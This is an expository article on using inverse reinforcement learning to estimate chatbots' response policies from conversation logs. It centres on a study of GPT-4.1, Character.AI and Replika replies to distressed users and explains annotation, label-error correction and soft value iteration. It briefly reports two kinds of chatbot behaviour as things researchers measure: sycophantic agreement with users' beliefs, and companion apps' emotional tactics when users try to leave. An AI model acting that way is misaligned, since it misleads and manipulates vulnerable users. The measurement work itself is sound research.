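# Inferring a language model's response policy from conversation logs with inverse reinforcement learning

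## What it means to infer a chatbot's policy from its conversations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a goal from behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent could take in each situation, and the analyst searches for one that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. For years, researchers typically applied IRL to drivers, robots and helicopters. Since 2024, they have also applied it to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots.

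The main study of deployed chatbots, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026), applied IRL to about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. It examined how each system tends to reply when a user is vulnerable and found three recognisably different profiles.

### One exchange, taken apart

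Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her dog died and she can't stop crying. The chatbot asks her what the dog was like. She answers that he was fourteen and that she should have noticed he was ill. The chatbot suggests she call a friend who knew him.

Reinforcement learning typically describes such a sequence as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent is in some situation, takes an action, and ends up in a new situation. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the new situation depends only on the current situation and action.

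The *state* is the analyst's record of the situation before a reply. It might be "distress about an outside event" for the chatbot's first reply and "distress about herself" for its second. The *action* is the reply, also reduced to a category. The first reply is a question and the second is advice. These categories omit the dog and nearly all the other details of the conversation.

The *response policy*, written π(a|s), is the probability of each kind of reply given the state. A hypothetical chatbot might answer distress with a question 60% of the time, comforting words 30% and advice 10%. A single exchange is only one draw from this distribution, so an analyst needs many distressed users to estimate the percentages.

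The *transition model* gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and action. In a conversation, it describes how users react. When the chatbot asked about her dog, this woman began blaming herself, but someone else might have told a funny story or closed the app. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The transition model is then trivial, because adding a given token to a given text always yields the same longer text. When an action is a whole reply, the next state depends on how the user responds, so the analyst has to estimate the transition model from the conversation logs.

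A *reward* is a number attached to taking an action in a state, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent that plans ahead tries to maximize the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one turn later. Suppose advice gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while a question gives 0.5 now and leads to a turn that gives 1. The total is then 1 for advice and 0.5 + γ for the question. If γ is 0.9, the question is better, with a total of 1.4; if γ is 0.3, its total is only 0.8 and advice is better. The effect of γ also depends on the size of a step. When each step is a token, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, setting γ below 1 favors short answers, whereas γ = 1 makes a correct answer of 300,000 tokens as good as one of 300.

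### From reward to behaviour, and back

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward, the agent tries different actions, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward. This suits a game such as Go, where the rules determine who wins. Nobody has a comparable rule for what makes a good reply to a grieving stranger, so Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process whose reward is missing.

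Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a chatbot. Annotators compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a separate program, the reward model, to give preferred replies higher scores, and then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. The reward signal is noisy because it rests on people's rankings, and it is also sparse.

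IRL runs in the other direction. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its early mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They offered three algorithms. Two of them need the agent's entire policy, and the remaining one works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is the position of anyone holding a chat log. They also gave two reasons for wanting the answer. One is apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from someone who has it. The other is to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. (They already knew that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy.)

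In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally, since real drivers don't always take the best road. Their model gives every route some probability, which rises exponentially with the route's reward, so poor routes are possible but less likely than good ones. They collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and treated each of about 300,000 road segments as a state. On trips held back for testing, the route the model rated most likely overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

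*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the approach from settings like driving, where a left turn always leads to the same road, to settings where an agent may have a good idea of what could follow its action but learns what does follow only after acting. Among all policies that match certain averages in the data, the method chooses the one that is otherwise as random as possible, with each decision depending only on what has happened so far. The resulting policy picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. This method is called maximum causal entropy IRL, and it is the version that Chu and colleagues use. It suits conversation because the same reply can lead two users to respond differently.

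"IRL for language models" can mean two different projects. In most of the work that Sun and van der Schaar survey, developers infer a reward from human preferences or demonstrations to train a model with it. Here, an outsider makes inferences from the chatbot's own replies.

### Policy, effective reward and training objective

A reader might hope to learn three things from a chat log, and they are easy to confuse. An invented case shows how they can differ. A developer trains a model with RLHF, and the annotators mostly prefer practical advice in replies to distressed messages, so the reward model scores advice highly. A second company licenses the model for a companion app and adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling the model to ask open questions and give advice sparingly. In the app's logs, the model responds to distressed users with a question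 60% of the time, comfort 30% and advice 10%.

Those three percentages are the response policy for that state. They describe what the app does.

The *effective reward* is a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be near-optimal. It is easy to calculate if γ is 0, so that only the present turn counts. The probability of each reply is then proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the reward for a question must exceed the reward for advice by ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.79 and the reward for comfort by ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69. These numbers summarise how the app behaves, assuming it behaves like something pursuing a reward. Nobody at either company needs to have written them down, and nothing inside the model has to correspond to them. With a larger γ the numbers would change, since a question's value might then depend partly on what users say next.

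The *training objective* is the quantity that the developer's procedure optimised, here the reward model's score. It ranks advice above questions, which is the reverse of the effective reward. Both rankings are correct, because the objective shaped the model, while the log came from the *deployed system*, which is the model plus its system prompt, memory, filters and sampling settings (which control how random its word choice is). An analyst who mistook the effective reward for the training objective would wrongly conclude that the developer had rewarded questions.

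Chu and colleagues also say that IRL cannot recover a platform's training objective from transcripts, and that their estimates support statements about how the systems respond, not why. This is a narrower claim than the name "inverse reinforcement learning" suggests, but I think it is correct, because the invented app's logs would look the same if the developer had rewarded questions from the start and the second company had written no instruction.

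### Why an outsider works from logs

A researcher or regulator who wants to know how a commercial companion app treats its users usually can't inspect its weights, training data or reward model, because these belong to the company. Chu and colleagues note that platforms rarely disclose what their RLHF process rewarded or what their safety policies are. They also cite earlier research in which such information, even when disclosed, often failed to predict what the system did in deployment. Someone who knew the training objective would therefore still have to examine the app's behaviour.

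Researchers usually examine chatbots' behaviour with a scripted audit, in which they write test messages, such as disclosures of a crisis, send them to several chatbots and score the replies. Every system gets the same messages, which is a strength, but the messages don't come from real users, and each test is often a single message. Users of companion chatbots return over days and weeks to a system that may remember them, and what they disclose depends on what went before. A chatbot could pass every single-message test and still, over a month, come to ask distressed users fewer questions. Some researchers have studied real companion conversations and documented, for example, the emotional tactics that apps use when a user tries to leave. Such studies catalogue behaviours but don't give the probability of each kind of reply in each kind of situation, which is needed to compare two systems,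 or one system with itself a month later.

An analyst working from logs lacks an auditor's control over the conversations. Replika's users and GPT-4.1's users are different people who say different things, so a difference between two estimated policies may come partly from the users. Chu and colleagues therefore treat their cross-platform contrasts as differences between datasets and deployment contexts, not as properties of the platforms alone. The analyst also cannot test what would have happened after a different reply. Sun and van der Schaar call this the offline setting and warn that a policy learned in it is limited by the behaviour in the data.

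### Earlier uses in dialogue research

Researchers applied IRL to dialogue well before the current chatbots, in work on task-oriented systems such as those that book hotels or take spoken commands. Engineers trained these systems by reinforcement learning, which requires far more practice conversations than real users will tolerate. In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) therefore used IRL to build artificial users, treating the person as the agent to be modelled and the dialogue system as the environment. In *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, the same team then imitated distinct types of user found in one collection of dialogues.

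The other use was to replace rewards that designers had written by hand. *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems* (Pietquin, 2013) also aimed to do this, by observing expert humans. *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare* (Chinaei and Chaib-draa, 2014) extracted eleven user intentions from 2,853 utterances for a voice-controlled wheelchair. It used these intentions, such as "turn right a little", as states and learned a reward under which the best policy carried out the correct command in all eleven. The learned reward was odd in places. When a user wanted to turn right a little, for example, it rewarded following the right-hand wall about as highly as turning, because the two intentions shared the keyword "right". The policy computed from this reward still chose the turn.

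Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, applied this at a larger scale, using 10,483 dialogues between people about hotels, restaurants and similar tasks. The handcrafted reward they compared against subtracted 1 point per turn, added 80 for a completed task and subtracted 40 for a failed one. This reward favours finishing quickly, so a system might book a three-star hotel for someone who had asked for five stars, without checking first. It also gives little information about which turn went wrong. Takanobu and colleagues instead trained a reward estimator to distinguish human dialogue from the system's, one state and action at a time, and trained the system alongside it. They reported markedly higher task success than with handcrafted rewards. Training the estimator and system against each other may not be necessary, since *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs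 well?* (2023) proposes a way to estimate the reward without doing so.

All of this work used IRL to build systems. It treated the people in the data as users to imitate or experts to learn from, and it judged the results by practical success. Takanobu and colleagues, for example, could count a dialogue as a success if the system had supplied everything the user requested and made a matching booking. A conversation about a dead dog has no comparable outcome to check. When the chatbot is the agent under study, the users become part of its environment, and its recorded behaviour is not treated as a model to copy. The purpose is the other one Ng and Russell gave for IRL, which is to find out what goals an existing system acts as if it were pursuing.

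The emphasis also moves from the reward to the policy. Chu and colleagues describe using IRL to estimate the response policy in a way that accounts for how users react and makes the estimates more stable where data are sparse. The obvious alternative is to skip the reward and count how often each reply follows each state. IRL is therefore worth using only if it does better than the counts somewhere, most plausibly in the states that appear least often in the log.

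## Turning conversation logs into states and actions

Counting and IRL both need the same situation to come up many times, so that the analyst can see how the replies to it vary. Messages longer than a few words rarely appear twice, so neither method can start from raw text. The analyst must first choose a limited set of categories or measurements to describe each conversation, and the inferred policy will omit anything that set leaves out.

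### Tokens, whole replies and labelled turns

The most detailed description, given in Sun and van der Schaar's survey, treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) use this description in *Insights from the Inverse* to study small language models trained to avoid toxic language. It preserves every difference in wording, such as that between "he died" and "he passed away". But states almost never recur, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of only three tokens can take 125 trillion forms. Joselowitz and colleagues get around this by representing text as a fixed set of numerical features, taken from a language model's internal representation, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. In practice they also score whole outputs, so the reward they learn gives each finished text one number. Their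 setup leaves out the user, because the episode ends when the output does.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treat the whole reply, rather than each token, as a single action. The state is the prompt, and the episode ends once the model has picked a completion and received a reward for it. This set-up is known as a contextual bandit. They chose it to avoid assumptions about what happens over many turns, which often don't matter when a model has to answer only once. It suits their data, which pair two completions of the same prompt, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from a baseline model. A chat log contains no such pairs. The woman whose dog died got one reply to each message, and nobody knows what another model would have written. Their reward also depends only on the completion, so it can't reflect whether a reply suits the situation. For example,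 "What was he like?" would earn the same reward after a bereavement as after a first date.

Chu and colleagues use the coarsest description, with one category for the user's last message and one for the chatbot's reply. With five kinds of message and seven kinds of reply, the response policy has only 30 free numbers (six for each state, since the seven shares must add up to 1) and the transition model has 140 (four for each of the 35 message-reply pairs). An analyst can hope to estimate that many from a few hundred conversations, and can print the whole policy on one page beside another system's. Unlike the other two set-ups, a turn-level model includes the user's next message, so it can also represent how people react, for example whether distressed users keep talking after a question and change the subject after advice.

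What a turn-level model can't express is any difference within a category. A careful plan for the first week after a death and a breezy suggestion to take up yoga are both advice. If a chatbot's advice got worse every week but no more or less frequent, its estimated policy wouldn't change. Finer categories would help, but Chu and colleagues found during development that they lowered agreement between annotators. They would also leave fewer examples in categories that are already rare, and those tend to be the ones that matter for safety. (Whether the last message alone says enough about the situation is a separate problem.)

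### Where the conversations came from

Chu and colleagues reused transcripts that Hwang, Li and colleagues gathered for *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025). Hwang and colleagues recruited 320 people through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and kept 303. All were US adults who used Replika or Character.AI, then the only two popular companion apps that let users export their chats. Participants received $5 for a survey and another $15 if they shared a chat history, which 167 did. The others could prove they used the app with a screenshot of their companion's avatar.

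The corpus is self-selected at more than one stage. It leaves out people who don't take paid surveys, the 45% of participants who kept their chats private, and any conversation a donor chose not to share. People with the most intimate or embarrassing conversations presumably had the most reason to decline, and users may be most vulnerable in those conversations. We can't tell from the donated transcripts whether these people did decline more often.

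Chu and colleagues kept 145 of the 553 donated transcripts: 98 of 496 from Character.AI and 47 of 57 from Replika. They removed transcripts with little beyond greetings, and roleplay in which the user wrote as a narrator or a fictional character, because a chatbot's reply to a fictional character's distress doesn't show how it treats sincere distress. The Character.AI results therefore describe about a fifth of the transcripts its users donated. Those 98 transcripts cover many user-made characters, whose settings the export doesn't record, and about a third of the transcripts are mostly about coding help. The filter removed only whole transcripts, so the remaining ones still contain plenty of lighter roleplay.

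The GPT-4.1 conversations come from a second, controlled study. Hwang and colleagues invited the 139 donors whose records spanned more than a month to talk to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, and paid them $6.50 a week. The system prompt described the model as an AI companion and instructed it to listen, respond, and keep every reply under 150 words. The software also cut replies off at 200 tokens and supplied each person's earlier sessions as context. In these results, "GPT-4.1" means that deployed system. The same model in ChatGPT might well write longer replies that mix comfort, advice and a question.

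Of the 110 participants who completed the first week, 84 completed the fourth. If the people who disliked the chatbot left first, the later weeks over-represent those who liked it. Because these participants were also donors, some people probably appear in both halves of the corpus. The bigger difference between the halves may be that one comes from paid weekly appointments, while the other comes from private conversation that users started for its own sake.

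The 386 GPT-4.1 transcripts contain 14,386 turns, the 98 from Character.AI contain 6,304, and the 47 from Replika contain 26,492. Replika has the fewest conversations but over half of all turns. Its conversations have a mean length of 564 turns and a median of 30, because a few very long transcripts raise the mean. The 24 shortest contain at most 720 turns in total, so the 23 longest contain at least 97% of the Replika turns.

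Turns from one conversation resemble each other, so a thousand turns with one lonely user carry much less information about Replika than a thousand turns with a thousand users. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence in turn-level analyses of chatbot conversations, which applies equally whether people or language models made the labels. Chu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations instead of single turns, but they warn that their intervals for Replika may still be too narrow.

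### Five kinds of message and seven kinds of reply

Chu and colleagues developed their coding scheme, the AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy, from a draft codebook based on clinical research and earlier work on chatbots. Two of them independently coded 1,000 turns in ten rounds of 100, reading up to four earlier turns for context. After each round, the team compared codes, settled disagreements, and merged or split categories. Finally, they checked the result against older schemes. For example, the split between external and internal distress corresponds to a 1992 questionnaire that separates worries about work, money and relationships from worries about lacking confidence or having an aimless future.

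The tables below give the categories with invented examples. The shares are for all three systems together.

| State (user's message) | What it covers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External distress | Distress with an outside cause, such as a person, a loss or the chatbot | "My dog died this morning." | 18.9% |
| Internal distress | Distress from the user's own mind, body or actions | "I feel empty and I don't know why." | 5.4% |
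| Help-seeking | A request for help with a personal problem, or acceptance of help | "How do I tell my kids?" | 7.0% |
| Belief expression | A real-world belief or generalisation | "People only call when they want something." | 2.2% |
| Not vulnerable | Casual chat, facts, hobbies, roleplay | "Any good films out?" | 66.6% |

| Action (chatbot's reply) | What it covers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
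| Boundary, pushback or referral | Refusing, disagreeing, reframing, or pointing to outside help | "You couldn't have known he was ill." | 2.1% |
| Relational caring | Availability or companionship | "I'm here whenever you want to talk." | 6.3% |
| Functional support | Advice, exercises, information | "You could write him a letter." | 15.2% |
| Follow-up question | Asking the user to say more or reflect | "What was he like?" | 18.2% |
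| Emotional validation | Affirming feelings | "That sounds heartbreaking." | 10.6% |
| Belief agreement | Endorsing the user's belief | "You're right, people are selfish." | 1.9% |
| Other | Small talk, roleplay, missed cues | "Sleep well!" | 45.7% |

Belief agreement and "other" have no close counterpart in the older schemes. Chu and colleagues included belief agreement to capture sycophancy, where a chatbot endorses whatever a trusting user believes, and "other" to capture replies that fail to engage with a vulnerable user. In practice, "other" replies are mostly harmless. A second language model used to sort them labeled only 0.62% as resembling deflection. Small talk accounted for 68% of "other" replies on GPT-4.1, and roleplay for 66% on Replika.

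Some of the boundaries are hard to apply, and two careful annotators could disagree about the grieving woman's second message, in which she says she should have noticed her dog was ill. She is expressing guilt about her own actions, which the annotation instructions list under internal distress. But the instructions also call for external distress when the context shows that an outside event is causing the self-doubt, and the dog's death plainly is.

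Mixed replies are similarly hard to label. Chatbots often express sympathy and then ask a question, as in "That sounds awful. What happened?" The published definition counts this as a follow-up question, whether or not validation comes first. But Chu and colleagues prompted their automatic annotator to label the reply's dominant intention, and their prompt defined a follow-up question as one with no emotional validation. Either label is defensible under those instructions. The published and prompt definitions of functional support differ in the same way.

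The prompt also contains two overrides that affect how to read the results. A reply that suggests a crisis line or a professional counts as boundary, pushback or referral regardless of what else it contains, so a warm reply that asks three questions and mentions a therapist goes into the same category as a flat refusal. In heavy roleplay or small talk, the label is "other" even when the chatbot asks a question, so "What did you have for dinner?" doesn't count as a follow-up question.

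### How well a language model applied the categories

Chu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to label the full corpus. They gave it the categories, the turn to label and up to four earlier turns, and had it label users' messages and chatbots' replies in separate passes. They included no worked examples because they worried that the model would copy the examples' surface features.

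To test Gemini's labels, two of the authors independently labelled 300 exchanges, each consisting of one message and one reply. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If p is the share of items on which two annotators agree and c is the share expected by chance, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c). For example, 80% agreement when chance would give 40% yields a κ of 0.67. Gemini's κ was 0.70 with one author and 0.59 with the other, and the two authors' κ with each other was 0.66. Gemini therefore agreed with each author roughly as much as they agreed with each other.

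The authors could also give a turn a second label. When any overlap counts as agreement, their κ with each other rises to 0.81, compared with 0.78 and 0.70 for Gemini. Gemini gave only one label per turn, so it had fewer chances to overlap. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns similar categories, such as validation and caring.

A single κ for all categories can hide poor agreement in one of them. Precision and recall, computed for each category, can reveal it. *Precision* is the share of Gemini's labels in a category that the author agreed with. *Recall* is the share of the author's labels in that category that Gemini also assigned.

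| Reply category | Precision (author A, author B) | Recall (author A, author B) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, pushback or referral | 0.85, 0.92 | 0.29, 0.34 |
| Relational caring | 0.74, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.30 |
| Follow-up question | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.78 |
| Emotional validation | 0.50, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.52 |
| Belief agreement | 0.91, 0.55 | 0.31, 0.46 |

Gemini labelled follow-up questions well, and the study's main finding about change over time depends on them. When it used the label "boundary, pushback or referral", it was usually right, but it missed about two thirds of the cases. Chu and colleagues report that it mostly labelled missed pushback and missed belief agreement as validation. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, since a reply that sympathises before it disagrees looks a lot like validation. They give no precision or recall for "other", for any of the user states, or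 for functional support, even though the main contrast between GPT-4.1 and the two companion apps depends on functional support.

As a further check, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, relabelled a fifth of the conversations using the same prompts. It agreed with Gemini on 86.5% of user states and 75.6% of replies, and the main results held with its labels. Chu and colleagues also had Opus repeat the labelling with 8, 12 and 16 earlier turns of context instead of four. With 16, about 95% of its state labels and 90% of its reply labels stayed the same. They conclude that changing the annotator changes the labels 3 to 5 times as much as quadrupling the context. Their published percentages give smaller ratios, about 2.9 for states (13.5% changed against 4.6%) and 2.3 for replies (24.4% against 10.4%).

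### Correcting a rate for label errors

Chu and colleagues leave the labels uncorrected and describe the reported rate of boundary, pushback or referral as a lower bound. Their figures allow a rough guess at the true rate, though the calculation that follows isn't theirs. Gemini put 480 of 22,878 replies in this category, or 2.10%. By author A's standard 85% of those are right, which makes 408 genuine cases. If those 408 are only 29% of all the genuine cases, there are about 1,400 in total, or 6.2% of replies. Author B's figures give 5.7%. The true share would then be near 6%, almost three times the reported one. (The paper's own breakdown of this category by platform adds up to 514 replies, not 480, which would raise these results by less than half a percentage point.)

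Precision is the weak point because it depends on how common a category is. The 300 exchanges were a stratified sample, which deliberately contains more of some kinds of exchange than a random draw would. Suppose, for illustration, that 38 of the 300 replies were genuine cases, and that Gemini flagged 11 of them and 2 others. These counts reproduce author A's precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.29. The 2 false alarms are only 0.76% of the 262 other replies, but the corpus contains far more such replies, and the same rate would produce about 166 false alarms there. Only 314 of the 480 flagged replies would then be genuine, so precision would fall to 0.65, and the category's true share of the corpus would be 4.7%.

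The standard formula for this adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for labels made by language models:

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share that the model labelled positive, q₁ is its recall, and q₀ is its specificity, the share of negative cases that it correctly labels negative. The formula doesn't use precision, but its estimate is unreliable when a category is rare or recall is low. With five false alarms in the invented sample instead of two, it would put the true share at 0.7%, so the reported 2.10% would no longer be a lower bound. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme example in which only 0.1% of items are genuine and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged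 items wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In the invented sample, the denominator is about 0.28.

Recall may also be overestimated. If Chu and colleagues stratified their sample by Gemini's own labels, the sample's precision would hold for the full corpus, but the sample would contain too few of the replies that Gemini did not flag, and so too few of its misses. The true share could then exceed 6%.

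An undercount is still the more likely explanation, because Opus also found more of these replies. Over the four weeks of GPT-4.1 conversations, Gemini put between 0.97% and 2.50% of replies in this category and Opus put between 2.9% and 6.0%, two to three times as many. Opus's labels aren't ground truth either, but its figures are consistent with the rough correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar problem with a language model that checks conversations with transaction agents for defects and finds roughly a fifth of them. In the paper's illustrative calculation, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper treats this range as an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because the recall figure refers to types of defect while the reported rate refers to turns.

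Missing two thirds of the cases everywhere would shrink a category without distorting comparisons between states, weeks or platforms. Errors that vary with the structure of the conversation are worse, because they can create false differences. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, show this with 1.25 million news comments that people had already labelled. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 12% of the non-toxic comments toxic when they didn't contain the word "you", and 51% when they contained it or a similar word four or more times. Because replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth according to Haiku's labels. According to the human labels, it fell by 0.12. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with a κ of 0.9 could report any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The textbook correction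 for error rates more than doubled Haiku's false rise, to 2.02 points per level.

Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in dialogues between people and chatbots, so this particular bias may not affect companion transcripts. But all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested had it on the news comments, so agreement between Gemini and Opus can't rule out a shared mistake. Both could plausibly detect referrals to outside help more reliably than gentle disagreement, because the prompt's override makes referrals easy to recognise. Most of what Gemini flagged as boundary, pushback or referral on GPT-4.1 was referral, while on Character.AI and Replika it was mostly pushback. If Gemini does detect referrals more reliably, the estimates understate pushback on the companion apps more than on GPT-4.1, and a single correction for all three would leave that error in place.

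A more reliable remedy is for people to label a random sample of the corpus itself, in which every reply has a known chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning, which *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes, combines this sample with the machine's labels for the rest. It starts with a prediction for each reply and, if a person has checked that reply, adds the difference between the person's label and the prediction, divided by the reply's chance of being checked. If that chance was 1 in 50, a case of pushback that the machine missed counts as 50. The random sampling keeps the average of these corrected values unbiased, however biased the machine's labels are.

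This assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful when agreement between the two people who wrote the codebook is κ = 0.66. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a step for this case. Two people label the sample, and an expert then decides the correct labels for a random subset. The expert can review disagreements more often, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of review. In experiments with synthetic data and Wikipedia comments, this method had 10–17% less error than using the expert's labels alone, provided the initial labels were informative.

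Either method would need more human labels for companion chats than Chu and colleagues collected. Their 300 exchanges would average fewer than nine for each of the 35 combinations of state and reply, and rare combinations would have far fewer unless someone sampled them deliberately. Correcting the reply shares alone wouldn't be enough for IRL, because when Gemini labels gentle pushback as validation, the user's next message enters the transition model as a reaction to validation.

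## How maximum causal entropy IRL estimates a policy

An analyst can estimate a response policy just by counting how often the model gives each type of response in each state. If a chatbot answered 600 of 1,000 distressed messages with a question, the estimated probability of a question in that state is 60%. Maximum causal entropy IRL also produces a table of response probabilities for each state, but it first estimates a reward and then derives the probabilities from it.

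### The algorithm, step by step

The analyst first estimates the transition model by counting how often each next state followed when the chatbot gave reply a in state s. If the chatbot asked distressed users a question 100 times, and 70 of their next messages were also distressed, the estimated chance of staying distressed after a question is 0.7. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that these shares converge to the true probabilities as the log grows, provided every combination of state and reply keeps occurring. In a short log, some combinations are rare. One of the rarest states in Chu and colleagues' data had 32 training turns, an average of fewer than five for each kind of reply. The transition model is therefore least reliable in rare states, where policy estimates based on counting replies are also least reliable.

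The analyst next posits a reward R(s,a) for each combination of state and reply. With five states and seven replies, that makes a table of 35 numbers, and it can start with zeros everywhere. Given a reward, two equations determine how the agent would value each reply and each state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the possible replies a

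Q(s,a) is the long-run value of giving reply a in state s. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the ways users react. V(s) is the value of state s. For an agent that always chose the best reply, V would be the largest Q. Maximum causal entropy IRL instead sets V to the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q values, which is a soft version of that maximum. This gives 5.01 for two replies worth 5 and 0, and 5.69 for two replies worth 5 each. The extra 0.69 is a bonus for randomising between equally good replies. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this bonus lets the method treat an agent's inferior choices as random mistakes.

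Q depends on V and V depends on Q, so the analyst solves the equations by repetition, a procedure known as soft value iteration. It starts with V = 0 in every state, computes Q, uses Q to compute a new V, and continues until the numbers stop changing. The policy then follows directly:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

The steps so far compute a policy from a guessed reward. To infer the reward, the analyst compares that policy's behaviour with the log. If the chatbot answered distress with advice more often than the policy predicts, the analyst raises R for that combination, and if it did so less often, the analyst lowers R. Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that the difference between observed and predicted behaviour gives the right direction for adjusting the parameters, and that repeated adjustments converge on the best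 fit. Each adjustment requires solving for Q and V again.

Two additions deal with limited data. The first is a penalty on large rewards. The analyst subtracts λ times the sum of the squared rewards from the measure of fit, so that R moves away from zero only when the better fit outweighs the penalty. Ziebart and colleagues had already noted that averages from small samples are only approximate, and gave this as a reason to penalise the parameters. The second is the bootstrap, in which the analyst samples the original conversations at random with replacement, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, then recounts the transitions and refits the model. After many repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates serves as a confidence interval.

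Chu and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and λ to 0.01, and drew 1,000 resamples, or 500 when they compared platforms. At this γ, a reward 14 replies ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. They nevertheless call the result a short-horizon response policy, because the state records only the category of the latest message.

### A two-state example

In a smaller example, users are either distressed (D) or calm (C), and the chatbot either asks a question or gives advice. It asks 60% of the time in D and 20% of the time in C. A distressed user stays distressed with probability 0.7 after a question and 0.4 after advice. A calm user becomes distressed with probability 0.2 after a question and 0.1 after advice. The discount factor is 0.9.

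Suppose the first guess at the reward is 1 for asking a distressed user a question and 0 for everything else. Soft value iteration then gives V(D) = 9.49 and V(C) = 8.41. In state D, where the user is distressed, asking has a Q of 9.25 and advising has a Q of 7.96, so the predicted probability of asking is exp(9.25 − 9.49), or about 0.78. If only the current turn's reward counted, the probability would be 0.73. Including future turns raises it because questions tend to keep this user distressed, and the agent can get more reward in that state.

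For calm users, neither reply earns any reward, but the predicted probability of asking is 0.52 because a question is slightly more likely than the other reply to lead to distress. The transition model can therefore produce a preference in a state where the reward table has none.

The next table compares this guess with the invented chatbot's long-run behaviour, leaving out the discounting of later turns for simplicity.

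| State and reply | Observed per 100 turns | Predicted per 100 turns | log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, ask | 13.3 | 23.1 | −0.51 |
| D, advise | 8.9 | 6.3 | −0.92 |
| C, ask | 15.6 | 37.0 | −1.61 |
| C, advise | 62.2 | 33.5 | −0.22 |

The model predicts too many questions in both states, so the next adjustment lowers the two rewards for asking and raises the two for advising.

A shortcut in this case is to set each response's reward to the natural logarithm of its observed probability in the conversation log, as in the last column. If V is 0 in both states, Q equals R, and the equations give V(D) = log(0.6 + 0.4) = 0 and V(C) = log(0.2 + 0.8) = 0, which confirms the assumption. The policy is then exp(log π − 0) = π, so the predicted shares are 60% and 20%, as observed.

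That calculation uses neither the four transition probabilities nor the discount factor γ. They would also drop out if γ were 0.1 or if every user became calm after any reply.

### The variants that Chu and colleagues rejected

Some IRL methods attach rewards to states alone, so an agent earns the same reward for being with a calm user whatever it says. No state-only reward can produce the policy in the example. Under such a reward, two replies in the same state differ in value only through the states they lead to. In state D, the log-odds of asking over advising are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which must equal 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.4) × (V(D) − V(C)), so V(D) must exceed V(C) by 1.5. In state C, the log-odds are −1.39 and the corresponding difference in transition probabilities is 0.1, so V(D) must be 15.4 below V(C), which contradicts the result for state D.

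On the real data, Chu and colleagues counted how many of the five states each variant correctly predicted the chatbot's most frequent reply in. With a reward that depended only on the state, maximum causal entropy IRL was correct in one state. Linear maximum entropy IRL, the older method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to cab drivers, was correct in none because it predicted "other" in every state. With a separate reward for each state-reply pair, both methods were correct in all five.

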